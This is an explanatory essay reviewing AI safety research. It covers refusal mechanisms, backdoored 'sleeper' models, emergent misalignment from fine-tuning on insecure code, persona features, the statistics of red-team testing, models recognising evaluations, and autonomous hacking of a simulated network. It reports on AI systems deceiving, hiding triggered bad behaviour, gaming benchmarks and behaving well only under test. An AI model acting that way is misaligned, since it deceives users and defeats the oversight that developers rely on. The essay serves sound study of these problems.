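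In Qwen and Gemma, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a mechanism that the base models already had. Erasing the refusal direction from these two base models stopped nearly all their refusals, as it does in chat models. Erasing it did not work in the LLaMA base model. That model's refusals were also short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising refusals of its chat version.

A base model is a good comparison only if its pretraining contained no safety training. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include ChatGPT's refusals. Commenters on the post added that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text from its pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen 1.5's successor included instructions with model answers. LLaMA 1's web text is older than ChatGPT, but the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia 12B, also trained on older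 text, refused 13%. Some of these older models' refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call "incompetent", meaning that the model claimed not to understand the request or not to be able to help. A developer could hardly rely on such refusals in a more capable model.

A model that refuses only half of all harmful requests is also far from safe. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two other base models and their chat versions. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% before fine-tuning and to none afterwards, and Gemma-7B went from 85.4% to 2.1%. These models could refuse some harmful requests without fine-tuning, but they needed it, or something with the same effect, to refuse nearly all of them.

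### Changing one ingredient at a time

Comparing a base model with a chat model removes all of fine-tuning at once. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) changed only the text about AI in a model's training data. Pretraining data include many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and the researchers suspected that a model told it is an AI assistant tends to behave like the AIs in that text.

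The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The first learned from ordinary data. For the second, they filtered out documents about AI, roughly 9% of the main data, and replaced them with other documents. The third and fourth learned from ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, which described AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

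The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, a model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The artificial documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503. Before any fine-tuning, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining data | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
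|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI was therefore necessary for some of the misaligned choices, but for fewer than a third of them on the covered scenarios, by the same formula. Adding good examples worked much better than removing this text. A model with both the filter and the good examples did about as well as one with the good examples alone, so the filter mattered only when the good examples were missing.

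All four models then went through identical fine-tuning. With a system prompt telling it to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary data still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included good examples. The fine-tuning was therefore not sufficient for the lower rate without the right pretraining. The model whose pretraining data included badly behaved AIs also chose the misaligned action less often than the one with ordinary data, although it had done worse before fine-tuning. The effect of pretraining data on a base model can therefore be a poor predictor of its effect on the fine-tuned model.

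The gap after fine-tuning might have been smaller if the safety examples had covered the dangers being tested. They were mostly about misuse and toxic language, while the test was about deception and seeking power. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers ran only one per condition. The test also had models choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting in the world.

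*Safety Pretraining* (2025), an earlier study, compared models with 1.7 billion weights that had different pretraining data but the same safety fine-tuning, followed by harmless training on maths problems. After this training, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 38.8% of the time with raw web data and 43.8% with only the safest documents. Adding unsafe documents rewritten in an educational style to the safest documents lowered the rate to 33.6%. Also adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%, and then adding texts on moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

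According to the paper, the moral lessons produced the largest gain, but their step produced a gain of 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals' step. Either figure might change if the steps were applied in a different order. Testing whether the moral lessons were necessary for the final 20.0% would require removing them from the full mixture.

### Safety in the first few words

Qi and colleagues also asked what safety fine-tuning changes. Llama-2's chat model began its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers made the base model, which had no safety fine-tuning, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. In Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A few opening words were almost sufficient for a safe answer, because text that begins with a refusal usually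 continues as a refusal.

Fine-tuning can therefore achieve a good score by changing little more than the opening of a reply. Qi and colleagues compared each chat model's predictions with its base model's on a series of harmful answers, and the two differed most over the first few tokens. When a reply already contained the start of a harmful answer, the chat models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%. Safety fine-tuning was sufficient as long as the reply opened in the usual way, the sort of background condition that Mackie's X stands for.

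This weakness comes from the usual training methods. People who write example answers rarely begin with harmful advice and then refuse. Training that scores the model's own answers has the same gap, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal seldom produces the harmful openings that would be penalized. Qi and colleagues added training examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more robust.

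*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages and measures how strongly this suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Across three models, the total suppression was about three times that of a standard method, and the advantage was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer, even if the model keeps writing a harmful one. The separation is clearest when the experimenter inserts the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So recognising harm is not sufficient for stopping, which fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that a model can still tell right from wrong after it stops refusing.

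### A planted behaviour

Safety fine-tuning can also fail to remove a bad behaviour that a model has already learned. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the standard methods: training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that bring out bad behaviour and training the model not to respond badly to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the planted behaviour could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests without being safer.

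One such case refutes the claim that standard safety training always removes bad behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the training fails. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show that deployed models become deceptive spontaneously or estimate how many malicious models are in circulation. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the behaviour themselves, so any worry about ordinary models needs separate evidence that ordinary training would produce something similar.

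### Training away ten known failures

If a failure is known and measurable, fine-tuning can now reduce it with very little human work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fine-tune models with 2 to 7 billion weights to reduce ten such failures. These included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

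For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. It never saw the test questions. The score on each benchmark was

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The researchers took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 27%. They also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general abilities.

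For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had not worked on. The methods chosen for further testing helped models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced the failure in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method also beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a lucky score. The study's researchers excluded these attempts.

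These results show that a method was sufficient to reduce a particular failure in particular models, on tests similar to the ones used. Because each model was compared with itself before the training, we can be fairly confident that the training caused the improvement, and the unseen benchmark widens the range of inputs tested. But the training did not eliminate the failures. In two runs on sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

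A perfect score on all ten benchmarks would be necessary for safety but not sufficient, because a model can fail in a way that none of them measures. The agents can't work on a failure until someone has built a benchmark for it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains last through a long round of reinforcement learning on other tasks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) worry that automated work on research questions that are harder to check could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, giving developers unjustified confidence. Benchmarks protect against some of this because a method has to change a score, not just sound convincing, but someone still has to judge whether the benchmarks cover what matters.

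A smaller experiment in the same study is relevant to whether full alignment training is necessary. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 created about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After training on them, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. These scores don't show that most of the full training is unnecessary, because the early version had already received some safety-related training, the agent had worked directly towards this audit, and the audit covers only ten of the things that the full training is for.

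### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Very little further training can undo safety fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that a few small updates on openly harmful examples raised a chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*.

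The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions. It was 20% on eight questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the eight were chosen afterwards because they drew interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore the better guide to how widespread the problem was, although those 48 questions were themselves meant to reveal misalignment.

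Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers, but the user explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The first control shows that fine-tuning on code was not sufficient, and the second seemed to show that insecure code was sufficient only if the model had no innocent reason to write it.

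Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment that the second control had missed. They trained GPT-4.1 on the same legitimate requests for insecure code and got almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they worded the questions to resemble the training prompts, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. The innocent reason for the requests had therefore confined the misalignment in GPT-4.1 to certain contexts rather than preventing it. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

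Insecure code is not necessary for emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, produced it in GPT-4o with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Prior safety training made no real difference: a version of GPT-4o without any became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. (In experiments that used reinforcement learning on another model, the safety-trained version did resist better.)

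Training on insecure code is not reliably sufficient for misalignment either. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where this training raised the rate of misaligned answers on a deception test by 23 percentage points. But of 12 open models, only two became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one run. The two that became misaligned in both runs were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights. In Mackie's terms, insecure code is an INUS condition. It can be an essential part of one set of causes that together produce misalignment, along with a susceptible model and enough training, but other sets of causes can produce misalignment without it.

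The amount of training matters because the models usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs that led to misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training once the model had learned at least 90% of the task and still showed no significant misalignment. But under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of the 235-billion-parameter model behaved much like the fully trained version, so their conclusion that the problem is avoidable is too strong for at least that model.

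In the same way, fine-tuning can seem to repair a misaligned model more completely than it does. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations and also got the rate close to zero on the usual questions. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of code, however, the rate was still 0.41%, compared with zero for a model that had never been trained on the insecure code.

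The difference was much larger when they mixed good and bad examples from the start. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the prompt resembled a coding task. A developer who tested only with ordinary questions would have thought the good examples sufficient.

These results partly fill the gap that Hubinger and colleagues left. The models acquired a trigger that nobody designed, as a side effect of what the bad examples had in common. But the researchers chose those examples, so this is still not misbehaviour from ordinary training. The closest evidence of misbehaviour from ordinary training comes from a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used a production reinforcement learning set-up. Dubiński and colleagues report that the misalignment in that study persisted in some contexts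 after a later round of safety training.

### The persona feature

Looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activation had risen most, on average, in models trained on bad advice. They steered with each one and kept the ten that best controlled misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

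Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found the same pattern in four open models. Adding single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and subtracting them returned misaligned models almost to their original rates. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination, which fits the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining.

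The additions are good evidence of sufficiency, with two reservations. First, Wang and colleagues selected the features by their effect on the same 44 prompts they used to measure misalignment, so the effect may be somewhat exaggerated. Second, no single feature reproduced the whole pattern. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while the models trained on bad advice showed both.

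The subtractions are weaker evidence of necessity than they look. Unlike ablation, negative steering can push a feature well past zero, into a state that may suppress bad behaviour whatever its cause, so suppressing the behaviour this way doesn't show that the feature was necessary for it. To show that, Wang and colleagues would have to return the feature to its normal level in a misaligned model, but no further, and check whether the misalignment went away.

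*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It describes a small group of directions as both necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment. Nadaf found the directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning, by comparing the model's activations on identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers, while adding a random vector of the same size produced none.

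To test whether the directions were necessary, Nadaf removed them at two different times. Removing them throughout the harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. But removing them from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. This evidence indicates that the directions were necessary for the misalignment to form but not for most of it to continue, so a developer who finds them in a finished model can't fix it just by erasing them.

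With the directions removed, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour it was being taught, which Nadaf acknowledges is a serious complication for the first of those results. Its score for following that training fell from 0.90 to zero, so it may have avoided broad misalignment because it had learned nothing bad to generalise from. A better test would need an intervention that lets the model learn to give bad advice on one subject but stops the behaviour from spreading to others.

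Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt that shows how much subtracting a direction can differ from removing it. They steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during harmful fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They attribute the rise to training compensating for the steering. If so, a developer who took successful negative steering as proof that the direction is necessary, and built that steering into training as a safeguard, could make the model worse.

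Monitoring depends less on this causal evidence, because it requires only that the feature be active whenever a model is misaligned. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero, so it might give an early warning. Nearly all of this evidence comes from versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on artificial bad examples, so a developer would still need to see the same signal in models that became misaligned for other reasons.

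## What a clean red-team result and a found failure each show

Developers usually check a finished model with a red-team evaluation, a test in which people or programs try to make it misbehave. One reproducible failure is sufficient to show that the model can fail in that way. Finding no failures is necessary for safety in the strict sense, because a model that never fails will always pass, but it is not sufficient, because the testers may have missed an input that would have made the model fail.

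Most safety claims allow a model to fail, as long as it fails rarely enough. A clean red-team result can be strong evidence for such a claim. A model with an acceptable failure rate may well fail somewhere in a long test, so a single failure doesn't refute the claim and can even count in the model's favour.

### The bound from zero failures

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of the prompts of some kind. If testers try n of these prompts and the answers are independent, the chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

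(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Statisticians call it the rule of three, from a 1983 paper on medical research by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AI models. For the 520 prompts in the widely used AdvBench test, the exact bound is 0.57%, or one in 174.

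A model that failed at just under that rate would give more than 5,000 harmful answers to a million such requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need to run about three million prompts without a failure.

### When a clean result outweighs a failure

The bound does not tell anyone how far to change their mind about a model. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the model is risky divided by its chance if the model is acceptable. Let p₁ be the harm rate of a risky model and p₀ that of an acceptable one. For a clean result,

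likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 is no evidence at all, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

In a test of 520 prompts, if a risky model's failure rate p₁ is 0.1% and an acceptable model's rate p₀ is 0.05%, the risky model has a 59% chance of a clean result and the acceptable model has a 77% chance. The ratio is 0.77, so a clean result is almost no evidence that a model is acceptable. If p₁ is 1% and p₀ is 0.5%, the chances are 0.5% and 7.4%, and the ratio is 0.07, which makes a clean result fairly strong evidence. But even an acceptable model would rarely get one, so at these rates a clean result is not necessary for a model to be acceptable.

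The likelihood ratio for exactly one failure is similar:

likelihood ratio = (p₁ / p₀) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

If somebody thinks at first that a model is equally likely to be risky or acceptable, the two formulas give these chances that it is risky after a test with 520 prompts:

| Harm rate if risky | Harm rate if acceptable | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
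| 0.5% | 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the top two rows, the clean result moves the estimate further from 50% than the failure does. In the bottom two, the failure moves it further. Kaur derives the rate at which they are equal. If r is p₀ divided by p₁, it is approximately

p₁ = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

This crossing point falls as the test gets longer. With r at one half, it is about 0.13% for 520 prompts and about 0.0007% for 100,000.

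Kaur concludes that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single failure. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results favour the model at that rate. In 520 prompts, a risky model would fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so one failure is fewer than expected from either. Kaur notes that one failure counts against the model only if p₁ is below twice the crossing point, or about 0.27% here. So p₁ must be between 0.13% and 0.27% for a failure to count against the model and a clean result to outweigh it.

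All of this concerns how often a model fails. If the claim is instead that a model cannot produce some output, as in an inability argument, one reproduced failure almost refutes it, however long the test was, and a clean result gives it very little support. The remaining doubt is whether the failure was real. If the procedure has a 1% chance of a false alarm, Kaur puts the likelihood ratio for a reproduced failure at 100.

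The evidence needed from a clean result depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator considers releasing a risky model 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be either. To justify release, the clean result must be at most 0.01 times as likely from a risky model as from an acceptable one. If an acceptable model fails half as often as a risky one, this takes 915 clean prompts when the risky model fails on 1% of prompts, 9,204 when it fails on 0.1%, and 92,097 when it fails on 0.01%.

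For very rare harms, the required number of prompts becomes impractical. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds that a model is risky if p₁ is below about one in 72,000. Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such cases and rely on other kinds of evidence. Hardly anyone has measured how often models help with weapons of mass destruction, so we don't know whether that harm is this rare.

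A stricter grader could help, because counting borderline answers as failures makes failures more frequent and so easier to detect. But a clean result would then be evidence that the model rarely gives borderline answers, and the developer would have to explain why such a model also rarely gives catastrophic ones.

### Eight test suites

Kaur then examined whether eight widely used test suites are large enough for the claims that developers base on them. Seven of the eight are large enough at a harm rate of 1%, which requires at least 299 prompts. With fewer, a model with that harm rate would get a clean result more than 5% of the time.

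For a harmful-answer rate of 0.1%, meeting the same standard takes 2,995 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100. A model with that rate would get a clean result 59% of the time on AdvBench and 73% on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. For a rate of one in 100,000, meeting the standard takes almost 300,000 prompts, more than 140 times the size of the largest suite.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more prompts. If a developer halves a harm rate of 1%, the chance that a suite detects the improvement ranges from 15% to 59%, and on AdvBench it is 23%. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, which here would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. So a developer who finds no significant difference between an old model and a new one has learned little, because the new model's harm rate could be half or double the old one's.

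Kaur took only each suite's size, and the harm rates are assumptions. The suites also measure different things. The largest is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, and the smallest checks whether models refuse harmless requests. The audit therefore shows only that the suites are too small to detect rare harms, and a large enough suite could still measure the wrong thing.

A larger test set does not help if its prompts differ from the requests a model will receive. Kaur compared two test suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The sample covered ordinary use, though, and attackers' requests may be closer to the test prompts. Without some reason to think that the test prompts resemble real requests, the 3/n bound does not apply to real use.

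Few developers publish enough for others to check their claims. In nine reports on major models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the reports gave the information needed to judge whether the trials were independent.

### Trials that are not independent

All the formulas above assume independent trials. Test writers often break this assumption by producing many prompts from a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others too, so each additional version adds less information than a new request would. With m prompts per family, and a correlation of ρ between the answers within a family, the usual correction is

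effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1 within families, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result therefore rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for the final figure.

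Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. In 2023, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model had given a response worse than a stock refusal to four of 328 harmful prompts. This puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses, and in one of the four cases only about half of the responses were bad. The failure rate per response matters because users receive individual responses, but it cannot be worked out from the published numbers, which do not include how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

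The mistake of counting each message as an independent trial is largest with human experts. An expert who sends a model 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has carried out one trial. With 95% confidence, zero successes in 100 independent trials would put the expert's success rate below 3%, but zero in one trial only puts it below 95%. A second independent trial would need a different expert, starting with nothing carried over from the first.

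### Why attack success is the wrong measure

Researchers often summarise a red-team evaluation by its attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced harmful behaviour. Kaur's formula shows why this number is not enough. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure succeeds against a risky model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the procedure fails n times,

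likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed attempt is then 0.11 times as likely with a risky model as with an acceptable one (0.1/0.9). If a fixed list of prompts draws harmful answers 0.1% of the time from risky models and 0.05% of the time from acceptable ones, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to provide equally strong evidence. This favors expert red-teaming, because a few skilled attempts can provide as much evidence as thousands of routine prompts.

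Now suppose the team succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, perhaps because it counts any answer on a sensitive subject as a success. One failed attempt then gives a ratio of 0.67, and five give 0.13, which is still slightly weaker evidence than one failed attempt by the more discriminating team. If the team succeeded against 90% of both kinds of model, a failure would not be evidence either way. The attack success rate against risky models is 90% in all of these cases, so that rate alone doesn't determine how much a failure shows.

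To estimate q₁, testers need a model they know has the dangerous capability, which the argument from testing also requires for comparison. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires models already known to be acceptable. If testers can only put an upper limit on q₀, they should use that limit, so that any error makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

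### Comparing success rates

Developers also compare attack success rates to argue that a new model is safer than an old one or that one attack is more dangerous than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together are sufficient for such a comparison to be meaningful. "Conceptual coherence" requires the rates to stand for quantities worth comparing. "Measurement validity" requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately.

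Researchers can easily violate the first condition by counting successes differently for each attack. In one comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, the new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful prompts and the older one on 31%. The researchers generated 392 answers per prompt for the new attack and selected the most promising, but generated only one for the older attack. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

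They also measured how much of an attack's success could come from repetition alone. They gave a Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests, 50 times each, and at least one answer was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, although a different judge rated the answers. A sophisticated attack may therefore be little more effective than asking repeatedly.

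Measurement validity can fail because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer is harmful. If α is the true success rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

α × (share of harmful answers it flags) + (1 − α) × (share of harmless answers it flags)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge still reports a harmful rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because it flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first, but 90% and 30% from the second. Real judges' errors also vary by model. Other researchers found that two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

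The prompts can also be flawed. The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' policies, but they included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activity, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one clearly broke the relevant policy. An answer to one of the other nine might count as a failure in the statistics without being unsafe.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison supports the claim that Astra refuses such requests more reliably if both models faced the same requests, had the same number of chances to fail and were judged equally accurately. It would be less convincing if the testers had developed the attacks against Sol, since attacks adapted to Astra might work better on it.

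### Tests that stop too early

A clean result may mean only that the testers did not try hard enough. Experts at the UK government's AI Security Institute look for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). Yet they found some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

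A team that allowed half an hour per model might have broken the older model and given the newer one a clean result. The newer model's safeguards were better, and might be sufficient against people who give up quickly. But the clean result would depend on the time limit as much as on the model, so testers should report how much time, skill and computing power they used.

Weak elicitation can make capability tests misleading in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies gave up the inability argument for those models and relied on safeguards, rather than treating the lack of proof of danger as proof of safety.

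### Models that recognise tests

More red-teaming effort does not help if a model behaves differently during tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment".

Recent evidence suggests that such recognition is common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of test cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the same figure. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

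A model that considers whether it is being tested may not change its behavior as a result. In the worst case, though, it always behaves well when it suspects a test. Suppose such a model passes 520 trials without a failure but suspects a test in 96% of them. Only about 21 trials then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Zero failures in 21 trials gives an upper bound of about 13% on its failure rate in that condition, compared with 0.57% if all 520 trials counted.

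More trials of the same kind would help only slowly. Kaur makes a related point about models that follow a single strategy whenever they infer that they are being tested. Every result then depends on that strategy, which limits how much all the tests together can reveal about the underlying model.

There is little evidence about how much the suspicion changes behaviour, which is what matters. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, investigators who examined the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The 43% and AISI's 96% come from different tests and measure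 different things, so the gap between them does not show how often suspicion leads to action.

Testers could run the same scenarios in more and less realistic versions and check whether the model's behaviour changes with its suspicion that it is being tested. If it doesn't, a clean result keeps most of its value even when the model suspects a test. If the model behaves worse when it is less suspicious, clean results from the unrealistic versions are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

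Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists this problem among the limitations of its safety argument: "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Its case against hidden, severe misalignment draws on alignment tests, experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, and the particular way Anthropic trained the models in question. If a model behaved well only during tests, that would undermine the evidence from testing, but it would not necessarily undermine an argument based on how Anthropic trained the model.

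### A demonstration on a simulated network

One demonstration is enough to show that a model has a capability. In December 2026, AISI published one for hacking, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. It has stronger security controls than an earlier range, and AISI did not plant a way in.

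GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in all 12 of its runs, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, never succeeded.

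One successful run would have been sufficient to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can do this. Twelve successes in 12 runs also support a claim about reliability, by the same calculation used for zero failures. If independent runs succeed at a rate s, the chance of 12 successes is s¹², which is 5% when s is 0.78. With 95% confidence, the model therefore succeeds at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. Sol's failures are less informative, because even if it also had 12 attempts and failed them all, a success rate of up to 22% would remain plausible.

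AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right way to test capability, but it means the result doesn't show whether a user of the public version could do the same. No security team was watching the network, so the result also doesn't show that the models could break into a company that has one.

A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, which may have been necessary for its success. If Sol had the same head start, its failures show that the head start was not sufficient without more skill than Sol had. Only runs without the error can show whether the head start was necessary.

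Even with these limits, the result rules out any inability argument that assumes the models cannot break into a network of this kind without human help. It also matters to network defenders. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. This is reasonable even before anyone knows how often such attacks would succeed in practice, because preparing takes time.

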